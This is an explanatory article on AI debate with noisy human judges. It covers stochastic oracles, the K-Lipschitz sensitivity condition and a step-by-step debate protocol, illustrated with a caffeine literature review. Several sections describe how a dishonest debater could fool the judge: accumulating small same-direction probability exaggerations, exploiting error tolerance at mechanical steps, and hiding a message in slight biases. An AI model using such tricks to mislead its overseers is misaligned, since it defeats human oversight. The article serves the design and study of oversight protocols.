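# AI debate with a noisy human judge: stochastic oracles and claims about probabilities

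## AI debate and the noisy human judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which one won. Developers train both systems to win, in the hope that telling the truth is the winning strategy. The method is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that studies how to use limited human judgment to supervise tasks too long or difficult for people to evaluate directly.

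Most of the mathematical theory of debate assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, but real people disagree with one another. Doubly efficient debate, a theory that three Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, includes a version for judges whose answers vary. In this version, the debaters argue about how likely people are to say yes.

### The 2018 proposal

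Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither side has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer.

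"AI safety via debate" gives the example of deciding where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who knows nothing about passports can follow this exchange without weighing every fact about both places. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path down it. If both debaters are strong, the path they choose is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two professionals is better at Go by watching them play one game.

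Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. To support the claim theoretically, they replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and ask which problems debate can then settle. Working alone, this judge can answer only questions solvable in polynomial time. With two perfect debaters taking turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

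Counting prime numbers is an example of how such a weak judge can do this. Debater A states how many primes there are up to some huge number x, and how many of those are no larger than x/2. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range is also wrong, and debater B says which. A then splits that half and gives a count for each part, and B again picks the one that is wrong. After roughly as many rounds as x has binary digits, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

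The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only the pixels the debaters chose to reveal, one at a time, with one debater assigned to lie. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six randomly chosen pixels. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The figures with four pixels were 48.2% and 85.2%. This judge was a fixed program, though, so it would have given the same verdict on the same pixels every time.

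### What "doubly efficient" adds

The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater might then be able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real system can do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) try to remove this assumption for the honest debater in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. "Doubly" refers to the two parties that must work efficiently. The honest debater should do little more work than solving the problem would take anyway, and the judge should do far less. The honest debater must still win against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

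The motivating case for a doubly efficient protocol is a language model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and what counts as right depends on human judgment. Paying an expert to read the whole contract for each training example would cost too much. The protocol would show a human rater only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract.

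Proving anything about such a protocol requires a mathematical model of the human. The theory uses an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to the computation's questions. An oracle can also represent other outside data, such as search results or sensor readings. Li, Xun and colleagues observe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) that all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgment this way.

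The black box is also why debate needs two debaters. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s how one powerful, untrusted machine can convince a weak checker of any true PSPACE claim, but the method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody can write one for a person's judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the single-machine result fails once the computation may consult an oracle, while the two-debater result still holds. The paper then constructs single-machine protocols for restricted cases, such as computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

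The task is a list of instructions, which may be in ordinary language, and some of them call for a human judgment. The step count T is the number of steps it takes to carry out the instructions. The transcript is the record of what each step produced, a string of T bits whose last bit is the final answer. For a language model, the transcript is the text it writes while working through the instructions.

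When the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, debater A, who defends the answer yes, writes out the whole transcript of the computation. Debater B, who disputes the answer, names one step as wrong. The judge reads that entry and the earlier entries on which it depends, carries out the step (consulting a person if it requires human judgment), and rules for A if the entry is correct and for B otherwise. If the true answer is yes, A can write the true transcript, and any step B names will pass. If the true answer is no, a transcript that ends in yes must contain an entry that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and B can find it by running the computation. For a task of T steps, each honest debater spends time of order T log T, and the judge asks a person at most one question, regardless of T.

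The drawback is that A has to write everything down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this to asking a programmer for documentation that already answers every plausible criticism of the code. The 2018 game let debaters focus on one disputed part and leave the rest unwritten, but this also let a dishonest debater hide a flaw where neither side could find it.

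Two guarantees, called completeness and soundness, define what it means for a protocol to work.

- A protocol has completeness c if, whenever the right answer is yes, an honest A gets the judge to accept with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- It has soundness s if, whenever the right answer is no, an honest B keeps the probability of acceptance down to at most s, whatever A does.

The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it, and a smaller s is better. The protocol above has c = 1 and s = 0 because the honest side always wins. With randomness, the honest side is more likely to win but not certain to. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then makes its advantage as large as desired.

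### Why one answer cannot settle a disputed step

In their slides on doubly efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list noisy human judgment as the first challenge for the earlier theory. The paper illustrates the problem with a researcher who wants an AI system to combine the published studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Deciding whether a study has such a flaw requires judgment. Suppose that 75% of people would say a particular study does.

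Under the noiseless protocol, A writes "flawed" for this step, B names the step as wrong, and the judge asks one person. One time in four that person finds nothing wrong with the study, and A loses although it did nothing dishonest. If A had written "not flawed", one person in four would have agreed. So a single sampled answer can't settle whether the entry is correct. The problem also goes beyond sampling error. If the answer to a question is random, a faithful run of the computation will sometimes contain "flawed" and sometimes "not flawed", so neither entry by itself is a mistake for B to find.

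A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose there are ten studies like the one above and A writes "not flawed" for every one. A quarter of people would give that answer about any one study, but if someone asked one person about each study, all ten would say "not flawed" only about once in a million attempts. Irving and colleagues noticed the same weakness in 2018 while discussing simulations with random steps, where a debater could choose the noise so that every step looked plausible but the outcome was extremely improbable. They left designing a natural protocol for this case as an open problem.

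One could try to restore fixed answers by declaring the majority view correct. Many developers do something similar with training data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training methods combine conflicting opinions, notes that prominent systems reduce people's preferences to the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. This would work poorly in a debate. On a question that splits people 51 to 49, the judge would have to ask several thousand of them to learn which side has the majority, and the computation would then treat that question the same as one on which 99% agree.

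It is better to change what A asserts. Instead of "this study is flawed", A says "about 75% of people would say this study is flawed". This claim is either true or false, and the judge can test it by asking a number of people and comparing the fraction who say yes with A's figure. If B challenges the figure, A wins when the fraction is close enough to it, and B wins otherwise. Irving and colleagues suggested an early form of this idea in the 2018 paper. For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, they proposed making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if its defender had overstated that confidence.

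The claim about the task as a whole changes in the same way. A now asserts that the acceptance probability, the probability that the computation ends in yes, is at least 2/3. When the right answer is no, the acceptance probability is below 1/3. The theory covers only problems in which every case meets one of these two bounds. It also requires a limit on how far small errors in the stated figures can shift the acceptance probability, because those errors can accumulate over a long transcript.

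### Picking a person at random

A stochastic oracle formalizes "75% of people". It has a fixed probability of yes for each question, and each time someone asks, it returns a random draw with that probability. The draws are independent, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) specifies that this holds even when the same question is asked twice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret querying the oracle as picking a random person and asking them the question. The oracle can then be noisy even if each person always gives the same answer, because asking again means asking somebody else. The probabilities therefore depend on the population from which the people are drawn. If the raters are professional statisticians instead of members of the general public, the 75% may become 95%, and a debater who still says 75% would be wrong.

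They defend the reading by pointing out that developers already treat human opinion this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models. There, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Halpern and colleagues define the quantity of interest as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response to the second, which is a stochastic oracle restricted to one type of question. Developers usually add a formula on top. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each response i has a hidden score r_i, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

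e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)).

When two options have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of picking either one, and when one leads by about 1.1, the rater has a 75% chance of picking it. An early and influential application of this model, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make some mistakes no matter how obvious the better option is.

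The resemblance is limited because a stochastic oracle has no hidden scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual training methods treat conflicting answers as noisy observations of one shared truth, which the hidden scores represent. A stochastic oracle's probabilities for different questions need not be related, and the split in opinion is itself the fact that the debaters must get right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that human judgments define what is correct in this theory. If three quarters of people wrongly believe that a sound study is flawed, 75% is still the right figure for A to state, and B has no grounds to challenge it.

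### Predicting people and asking people

Formally, both debaters and the judge may consult the oracle, but in practice they do so differently. When a debater consults it, the AI system predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in its original training and from earlier debates. It is free to lie about the prediction. When the judge consults the oracle, somebody asks an actual person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues insist on real people here because the debate is meant to provide assurance that humans would agree with what the system does, and a prediction made by the system under examination cannot provide it.

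During training, people answer only the questions the judge asks. The debaters ask far more, since an honest debater in the noisy protocol estimates a probability at every step and draws many samples for each estimate. If people had to answer all of those questions, their work would grow with the length of the transcript and the method would save them no time. Instead, the debaters predict the answers, which uses computing power and is less expensive than human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which also measures debates by the number of queries the judge makes, describes human time as typically among the most expensive resources. After training, people answer no questions. The two systems still debate, but users accept A's output unless B objects to a step.

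This accounting works only if AI systems can predict people well, especially how their opinions divide. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer one response to another. Their best version of Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, reached a mean squared error of 0.076, against 0.107 for the best result from prompting alone. An error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of more than twenty percentage points, even after allowing for the noise in target figures based on only ten votes each. The votes came from another AI model playing a range of invented people. Larger and newer models should do better, but the noisy protocol requires errors below one percentage point. A less accurate debater can be honest and still lose a challenge, for example if it tells the judge 75% and the people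 the judge asks come out at 60%.

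## How small errors in many judgments add up

Even an honest debater can only estimate the probabilities it states. A small error in one estimate hardly matters, but a thousand such errors can add up and change the answer from yes to no.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 links. For each link, the computation asks a randomly chosen person whether it holds, and it outputs yes only if all 1,000 answers are yes. If everybody would agree with every link, the acceptance probability is 1. If 99.8% of people would agree with each link, it is 0.998^1000, or about 0.14. That is below one third, so the right answer has changed from yes to no, even though agreement with each link fell by only 0.2 percentage points. A judge would be unlikely to detect this drop by testing one link, because 100 people asked about it would usually all agree.

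In a longer argument, even smaller errors are enough to make rejection likely. If the argument has T links and a fraction 2/T of people disagree with each, the acceptance probability stays close to 0.14 however large T becomes. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce the stochastic oracle, they warn that changes of order 1/T in its probabilities may add up to a change in the outcome that does not shrink as T grows.

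### Replacing one answer at a time

If every probability is off by at most e, the output probabilities of a computation of T steps shift by at most T times e. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this bound in one line, and a standard argument proves it by replacing the oracle's answers one at a time.

Suppose two oracles, O and O', have probabilities of yes that differ by at most e on every question. We can define T + 1 versions of the same computation. Version i gets its first i answers from O' and the rest from O, so version 0 uses only O and version T uses only O'.

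Now compare version k − 1 with version k. Before the k-th answer both have used O', so they are equally likely to have reached any given point, and from the same point they ask the same question. Suppose O says yes to that question with probability p and O' with probability p'. After this answer both versions use O. Let a be the chance that the computation ends in yes if the k-th answer is yes, and b the chance if it is no. One version then ends in yes with probability pa + (1 − p)b and the other with probability p'a + (1 − p')b. The difference is

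(p' − p)(a − b).

Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so this difference is at most e in size. Getting from version 0 to version T takes T such replacements, so the acceptance probability shifts by at most T times e in total. The argument works even when later questions depend on earlier answers.

Steps that don't consult the oracle add nothing to the total, because they give the same result under O and O'. A transcript of 10,000 steps that contains 20 human judgments can therefore shift by at most 20e. The factor a − b measures how much the k-th answer affects the outcome. Where an answer rarely matters, an error in its probability adds much less than e to the total, so the bound is too pessimistic.

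### The K-Lipschitz condition

Some computations come nowhere near this worst case, and the noisy protocol saves human effort only for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe them with a number K. A computation M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if replacing O with any other oracle O' changes the acceptance probability by less than K times the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities. In symbols,

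sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O'(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O'(z) = 1]|.

Here x is the input to the computation, z is a question to the oracle, M^O(x) = 1 means the computation ends in yes when O supplies the answers, and "sup" means the largest value over all inputs or all questions. The name comes from the mathematical term for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input. By the replacement argument, K never needs to be more than about T.

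K determines how accurate the debaters must be. The protocol sets a precision parameter d to 150K, rounded up, and the proof compares the true oracle with oracles that differ from it by less than 1/d. The acceptance probability then shifts by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150 and small compared with the gap between 2/3 and 1/3 that separates a yes from a no. 1/d is about two thirds of a percentage point when K is 1, and less than a thousandth of a percentage point when K is 1,000. The number of people the judge asks grows with the square of K, so the method is impractical when K is that large.

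K depends on both the computation and the oracle, so the same instructions can be robust to small errors in one population and sensitive to them in another. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a computer-checked version of the proof, defines the condition slightly differently, letting fewer quantities vary, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

### Four ways to combine answers

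The simplest computations combine the answers to n questions by a fixed rule. The table gives K for four such rules, along with the largest shift in the acceptance probability when n is about 1,000 and every probability is off by at most 0.001.

| Rule | How people answer | K | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report one answer, chosen at random | Any way | 1 | 0.1 points |
| Majority | Evenly split on each question | About 0.8√n | 2.5 points |
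| AND (yes only if all say yes) | Everyone says yes | n | 63 points |
| XOR (yes if the number of yeses is odd) | Everyone agrees on each question | n | 43 points |

**One random answer.** The acceptance probability is the average of the n individual probabilities. If none of them moves by more than e, neither does their average, so K is 1 however many questions there are. (The definition has a strict inequality, so K must really be a hair above 1.)

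When changing an answer from no to yes can never change the result from yes to no, the Margulis-Russo formula gives the effect of very small errors. *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) states the formula for answers that all have the same probability of yes. If that probability rises slightly, the probability that the result is yes rises at a rate equal to the sum, over all the answers, of the chance that flipping that answer would flip the result. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) derives the formula by first giving each answer its own probability, which suits debate better because people agree more on some questions than on others.

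One answer decides a majority vote only if the others are exactly tied. When n is odd and people split evenly on each question, the chance of a tie among the other n − 1 answers is about 0.8/√n. Adding this up over all n answers gives a K of about 0.8√n. With 101 answers, the chance of a tie is about 8% and K is about 8. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) uses the same calculation to show that the sum stays of order √n whatever probability the answers share.

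K is much smaller when opinion is clearly on one side. If two thirds of people would say yes to each question, K is at most 6 for any number of answers, because the probabilities would have to fall by 1/6, from 2/3 to 1/2, before the majority was in doubt, and the acceptance probability can't change by more than 1. Small errors have almost no effect. With 99 answers, an error of one percentage point in every probability changes the acceptance probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

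A majority can also be very fragile. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that 50 out of 99 published papers support, where a mistake about any one of the 50 overturns the conclusion. If everyone agrees about what each paper shows, K is 50, because the count is always 50 to 49 and each of the 50 decides the result. If opinion on each of 99 questions is evenly split, K is only 8, because the total varies so much between runs that a single answer seldom decides the result.

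Under the AND rule, if everyone says yes to all n questions, lowering each probability of a yes by e reduces the acceptance probability from 1 to (1 − e)^n. For very small e the loss is almost exactly n times e, so K is n, the largest value the general bound allows. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) includes an exercise to prove that majority is the most sensitive of all rules of this kind when the answers are fair coin flips. Another exercise is to find a rule whose sensitivity grows in proportion to n at some other probability. AND is such a rule when every answer is almost certain to be yes.

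**XOR.** Suppose the n answers are certain, and each of them now flips with probability e. The result flips if the number of flipped answers is odd. Let D be the chance that this number is even minus the chance that it is odd. With no answers D is 1, and each further answer multiplies it by 1 − 2e, so after n answers D is (1 − 2e)^n. The chance of an odd number is therefore

(1 − (1 − 2e)^n) / 2.

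For n = 1,000 and e = 0.001, this is (1 − 0.998^1000)/2, or about 43%. The result is then little better than a coin toss, even though each answer is right 99.9% of the time. For very small e, the expression is close to n times e, so K is again n.

### Whether a fragile result means anything

The K-Lipschitz condition excludes every computation that behaves like the last two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters little, because any practical estimate of what people would say contains small errors. If such errors can change the outcome, they argue, it is in some sense not meaningful to compute it accurately, even with real human answers at every step. Their example is a population answering a yes-or-no question, where the mean of the answers hardly changes when a few people misreport, but the XOR flips if one person does. The 2023 preprint has the condition without this defence,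 which they added for the 2024 conference version.

Other researchers reason similarly. Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They consider robustness a natural assumption because human judgment is error-prone. Li and colleagues say one should be very suspicious of an argument that rests on fuzzy judgments but depends heavily on individual pieces of evidence.

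This is convincing for XOR. A yes requires an acceptance probability of at least 2/3, and the XOR of 1,000 answers can reach that only if, on average, fewer than one person in 1,800 gives the minority answer to each question. Surveys on matters of opinion show far more disagreement than that. When people disagree, the XOR has an acceptance probability near one half, so there is no right answer for a debate to find.

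Long chains of reasoning are a harder case. They are logical ANDs: a proof is valid only if every step is valid, and the legal contract that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to motivate their work is sound only if every passage is sound. In their later work on prover-estimator debate, they note that checking any transcript naturally breaks up in the same way. The whole is correct if the first and second halves are both correct, and each half can be split again, down to single steps.

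Part of the defence still holds for chains. If 1% of people would reject each of 1,000 links, the chance that all 1,000 answers are yes is about 0.00004. The right answer under the theory's definition is then clearly no, and small errors don't change it. For that chance to reach 2/3 in a chain of this length, the average rate of disagreement per link must be below about one person in 2,500. So a long chain can end in yes only if practically everyone accepts its links.

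But judgments on which practically everyone agrees are hardly fuzzy. When every competent reader accepts every step of a long proof, the conclusion means a great deal, and mathematicians rely on such proofs all the time. K is still about n, though, and the proof is hard to check. It takes hundreds of answers to tell a step that everyone accepts from one that 99.8% accept, and over 1,000 steps this difference decides the outcome. The defence treats a result that is hard to check as not worth having, which is reasonable for an XOR of opinions but not for a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that a related condition in prover-estimator debate, called stability, rules out "certain delicate, yet correct arguments".

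Designers can sometimes avoid this problem. Mechanical steps don't count towards K, so a proof that consists mostly of calculations a computer can check may contain few human judgments. Where people are nearly unanimous, designers can also treat their answers as fixed and use the noiseless protocol, in which B names a bad link and the judge asks one person about it. This works if almost everyone who looked at a false link would reject it, but not if every link in the chain is slightly doubtful, because B then has no bad link to name.

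Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. In a chain of 1,000 links that everyone accepts, replacing each single answer with the majority of 25 lowers K from 1,000 to about 4. If only 90% of people accept each link, the original chain has practically no chance of ending in yes, while the chain of majority answers ends in yes more than 99.9% of the time. The computation includes 25,000 answers instead of 1,000, but the debaters predict nearly all of them.

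However, redundancy also changes what the chain tests, from whether a randomly chosen person would accept each link to whether most people would. A link that a third of people reject therefore passes almost as easily as one that nobody rejects. Redundancy also does little for links on which opinion is close to even. If 51% of people accept a link, a majority vote of 25 people accepts it about 54% of the time, and one such link is enough to keep the whole chain's chance of being accepted below 2/3.

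### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The definition of K allows for the worst possible set of errors, but errors without a common direction usually change the result much less. Take the majority of about 1,000 answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. If every probability of a yes is 0.001 too high, the acceptance probability rises by 2.5 percentage points. If each is 0.001 too high or too low at random, most of the errors cancel and the typical shift is about 0.08 points. The first shift is larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of answers.

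Errors don't cancel when the true probabilities are at one end of the scale. If everyone accepts a link, its true probability is 1, so an estimate can be too low but not too high. An honest debater that is slightly and needlessly unsure about each of 1,000 such links therefore makes all its errors in the same direction, even though nobody has tampered with its figures.

A dishonest debater can make all its small errors in the same direction, so that they add up. Suppose that 99.85% of people accept each of 1,000 links. The chance that all the answers are yes is about 0.22, so the right answer is no. A claims that 100% of people accept every link, which would make a yes certain. If the designers wrongly took K to be 1, the judge lets a stated figure stand when it is within 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, of the fraction it finds by sampling. Each of A's figures is off by only 0.15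 points, so B will almost certainly lose if it challenges any link. If B doesn't challenge, the debate ends in yes. Either way, A wins nearly every time with a false answer.

If the designers had set K at 1,000, the permitted error would be a thousand times smaller and B would win a challenge at any link, but the judge would need a far larger sample. The condition is a safety requirement in this protocol because a dishonest debater can cheat if the designers underestimate K. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, an honest A needs stability to win, but B can defeat a false argument without it.

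K is also hard to know in advance, because it depends on how people would answer. A designer who knows only that a computation takes the majority of 99 answers can't tell whether K is 6, 8 or 50, and has to assume 50 to be safe.

People's mistakes can also be systematic. The oracle's probabilities already include random variation between people, but a misconception that many people share shifts the probability itself, so asking more people doesn't remove it. In their slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as a problem for future work, since debaters may learn to exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

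A small K gives little protection against such mistakes when they are large but rare. The bound is K times the largest error on any question, so a bias of 30 percentage points on a single question makes it useless even when K is only 4. The robustness that Chen and colleagues require covers this case, because it allows a small fraction of the answers to be completely wrong. Neither condition implies the other. For example, a computation that asks 1,000 questions and then reports the answer to the first has a K of 1, but one wrong answer in 1,000 is enough to reverse the result.

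## The protocol, step by step

The noisy protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues builds the transcript one step at a time. At each step, A states a probability, and a random draw with that probability fixes the entry. The debate then moves to the next step unless B challenges A's figure. In the noiseless version, A writes out the whole transcript in advance, but it can't do that here because each human judgment is partly random and later steps depend on the result.

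### The rules

The debaters and the judge know the question, the instructions for answering it, and K, which measures how sensitive the result is to small errors. The precision parameter d is 150K, rounded up. A claims that the instructions lead to a yes with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes this. Each of the T steps then goes as follows.

1. A states a probability p. This is its figure for how likely the next entry is to be 1, which stands for yes, given the earlier entries on which the step depends.
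2. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. Both copies are supposed to pick uniformly at random.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.62 and 0.55 give 0.17. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 1.
4. If the result is at most p, A writes 1 as the next entry. Otherwise A writes 0.
5. B either challenges A or lets the step stand.

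If B never challenges, the last entry is the verdict. If B challenges a step, the debate stops and the judge tests A's figure for it against real human answers.

The probability in the first step depends on the transcript so far. If an earlier draw removed a study from a literature review, A must base its later probabilities on a review without that study, even if most people would have kept it. The debate therefore follows only one of the paths the computation could have taken, and the debaters never have to describe the others.

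### Why both debaters supply the random number

In the earlier example, 75% of people consider each of ten studies flawed. If A could choose each entry itself, it could truthfully state 75% every time and still write "not flawed" ten times in a row, and B would have no false figure to challenge. A could do the same if it alone picked the random number, by picking one above 0.75 each time. If B alone picked the number, it could steer an honest A's computation towards a no.

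The debaters produce the number together because the protocol is meant to keep the judge's work small, however long the transcript is. The judge could draw the number fairly, but would then have to act at each of the T steps.

Adding modulo 1 makes the draw fair as long as A or B is honest. Suppose B's number is 0.3 and A's is uniformly random. If p is 0.75, the entry is 1 when A's number is at most 0.45, because the sum is then at most 0.75. It is also 1 when A's number is 0.7 or more, because the sum then reaches 1 and wraps around to a value of at most 0.3. These two ranges have lengths 0.45 and 0.3, which add up to 0.75. A different choice by B would move the ranges but not change their total length, so the entry is 1 with probability exactly p whatever B chooses.

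The argument fails if the dishonest debater sees the honest number before choosing its own. If A knew that B's number was 0.4 and wanted a result above 0.75, it could answer 0.5 and get 0.9. A also has to state p before it learns the draw. Otherwise it could wait for a draw of 0.751 and then claim 75.1% instead of 75%. This would change the entry, and the error can be too small for the judge to punish.

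### What cross-examination contributes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination as questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. With language models, developers can run the same model several times, or remove the earlier messages from its context before asking. This keeps each side's number hidden from the other, so the copy of A that picks a number can't adapt to B's.

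Researchers first developed cross-examination to solve a different problem, that of debaters shifting the meaning of their terms. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, in which one side argued for the wrong answer to a physics problem. In one about an iceberg containing an air bubble, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and air together in one part of the argument and the ice alone in another. When the opponent attacked either part, the debater could claim to have meant the definition that made that part true.

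Their remedy was to question a copy of the debater from when it made the claim, before it knew which objection was coming. The copy must commit to one meaning, which exposes the flaw in the argument, or risk contradicting itself. Nobody can copy a human debater, so they suggested stand-ins, such as a teammate who waits outside the room and answers the same question without hearing the rest of the debate.

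In the noisy protocol, the copies have the simpler job of supplying random numbers. The rules for cross-examination also let the judge read only part of the transcript. When B challenges a step, the judge needs only A's figure and the earlier entries that bear on that step.

Isolating the debaters helps only if the honest debater's number is unpredictable. Barnes and colleagues point out that if the debaters are copies of one model, each could predict how the other tends to answer. If a model asked to think of a number picks some numbers more often than others, a dishonest opponent can exploit this. An honest debater should therefore use a proper random number generator.

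Developers can also make the draw a fixed part of the protocol's code, so that the debaters don't control it. Irving (2023) does this in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, which presents the protocol as a short program for the computer-checked proof. Fixing the draw in the code also stops A from stating an accurate figure and then writing the wrong entry. Under the published rules, B should challenge whenever A breaks a rule, but the judge's test compares only A's figure with the sample, so it would not detect a wrong entry.

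### What happens in a challenge

To settle a challenge, the judge asks a sample of people the question at that step and calculates the fraction who say yes. If that fraction differs from p by at least 1/(4d), B wins the whole debate. Otherwise, A wins. The sample must be very large, because 1/(4d) is only about 0.17 percentage points even when K is 1.

B gets only one challenge, and its result decides the debate. If A's figure at that step passes, A wins even if it misstated the figures at other steps. B must therefore choose a step where it expects the sample to contradict A.

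The published rules let B challenge after seeing the new entry, while in Irving's program B decides before the draw. This makes little difference because a challenge tests the probability, not the draw. A dishonest B may dislike an entry that came out as yes, but an accurate probability still passes the test.

Many steps, such as adding two numbers in a statistical analysis, need no human judgment. The judge carries them out directly, and the correct p is exactly 0 or 1. The published rule still allows an error of up to 1/(4d) at these steps, as it does for human judgments, and A can exploit this. Suppose a computation checks 10,000 entries, all of which should be 0, and outputs yes if any of them is 1. If K is 1, A can state a probability of 0.001 for each entry and survive any challenge, yet at least one entry will almost certainly come out as 1. K does not prevent this, because it measures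 only errors in the oracle's probabilities. Designers can prevent it by requiring A to state exactly 0 or 1 at every mechanical step.

### How honest debaters play

An honest A simulates the current step many times, predicting how a randomly chosen person would answer each time, and states the fraction of "yes" answers as p. When B asks one of A's copies for a number, the copy returns a uniformly random number.

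An honest B simulates the same step independently and compares its fraction with A's. It challenges if they differ by at least 1/(2d), which is about 0.33 percentage points when K is 1. It also supplies a uniformly random number whenever A asks for one.

B's threshold is twice the judge's because both B's estimate and the judge's sample contain some error. Holland and colleagues show that if each is within 1/(8d) of the truth, a gap of 1/(2d) between the debaters guarantees that the judge will find a gap of at least 1/(4d). The higher threshold means B almost never makes a challenge it would lose, though it passes up some it would probably win.

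An honest debater has to be accurate about only one step at a time and doesn't have to plan ahead. An honest A doesn't need to know where the computation is going, and an honest B doesn't need to find the step that matters most to the outcome. A dishonest debater can plan as far ahead as it likes, but the protocol is designed so that this gives it little advantage.

### The caffeine review

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the review of studies on caffeine and learning. The researcher supplies a plan in ordinary language:

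- Search for studies of caffeine consumption and learning in college students.
- Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
- Combine the results with a random effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to vary from study to study.
- Use meta-regression to look for reasons why the studies differ.

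This plan is the computation. A carries it out and records enough to show that it followed the instructions, such as the passages that justify excluding a study. The oracle judges whether a study has a clear flaw. As in the earlier example, 75% of people would find one in the first study.

Suppose K is 1, the review asks whether caffeine helps, and the right answer is yes. A simulates the raters' answers about the first study and states that 75.01% would find a flaw. The isolated copies return 0.62 and 0.55, which sum to 0.17 modulo 1. This is below 0.7501, so A enters "flawed" and drops the study. For the second study, A correctly states that 10% of people would find a flaw. The copies return 0.31 and 0.48, which sum to 0.79. This is above 0.10, so the study stays in.

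An honest B would get almost the same figures from its own simulations and would not challenge either step. The debaters go through the remaining studies in the same way and then do the statistical calculations. If the last entry is yes, the judge accepts A's claim without asking anyone any questions.

A dishonest B might challenge the 75.01% anyway, hoping to keep the first study out of the "flawed" pile. The judge then asks a large sample of raters, and 74.99% of them see the flaw. The difference is 0.02 percentage points, well under the limit of 0.17, so A wins.

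If B doesn't challenge, an honest A can still lose by chance. With different random numbers, the first study would have stayed in the review and might have reversed the review's conclusion. A claims only that the instructions lead to a yes at least two thirds of the time, so up to a third of honest runs may end in a no. Repeating the debate reduces this risk.

Now suppose the right answer is no, and the first study found no benefit from caffeine. To get the study dropped, A claims that 90% of people would find a flaw in it. B's simulations give about 75%, 15 points lower, so B challenges. The raters also split about 75 to 25, and A loses the whole debate because of this one figure. Even without a challenge, the lie would only have raised the chance of dropping the study from 75% to 90%.

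If A were more cautious, it might say 75.15%. B would not challenge such a small exaggeration, and A would survive a challenge because the judge's limit is 0.17 points. But the study would be only 0.15 points more likely to drop out. Even if A exaggerates this much about every study, the chance of a final yes rises by at most 0.15 points because K is 1.

### Small biases over many steps

Small exaggerations can still serve another purpose. Holland and colleagues consider a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which A also wants to convey that neglected maintenance caused the damage. In their model, A shifts every figure slightly up to send one message and slightly down to send the opposite one. The shifts change how often the entries come out as 1, so a reader of the transcript can in principle work out the message. If each shift is smaller than 1/(16d), A's chance of winning changes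 by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The risk depends on the length of the debate. Holland and colleagues prove that A can convey an amount of information that grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. When K is 1, a shift of 1/(16d) is about 0.04 percentage points, so if opinion is fairly evenly divided at each step, a reader would need millions of entries to learn much from them. Larger shifts convey the message in fewer steps, but B is more likely to catch them.

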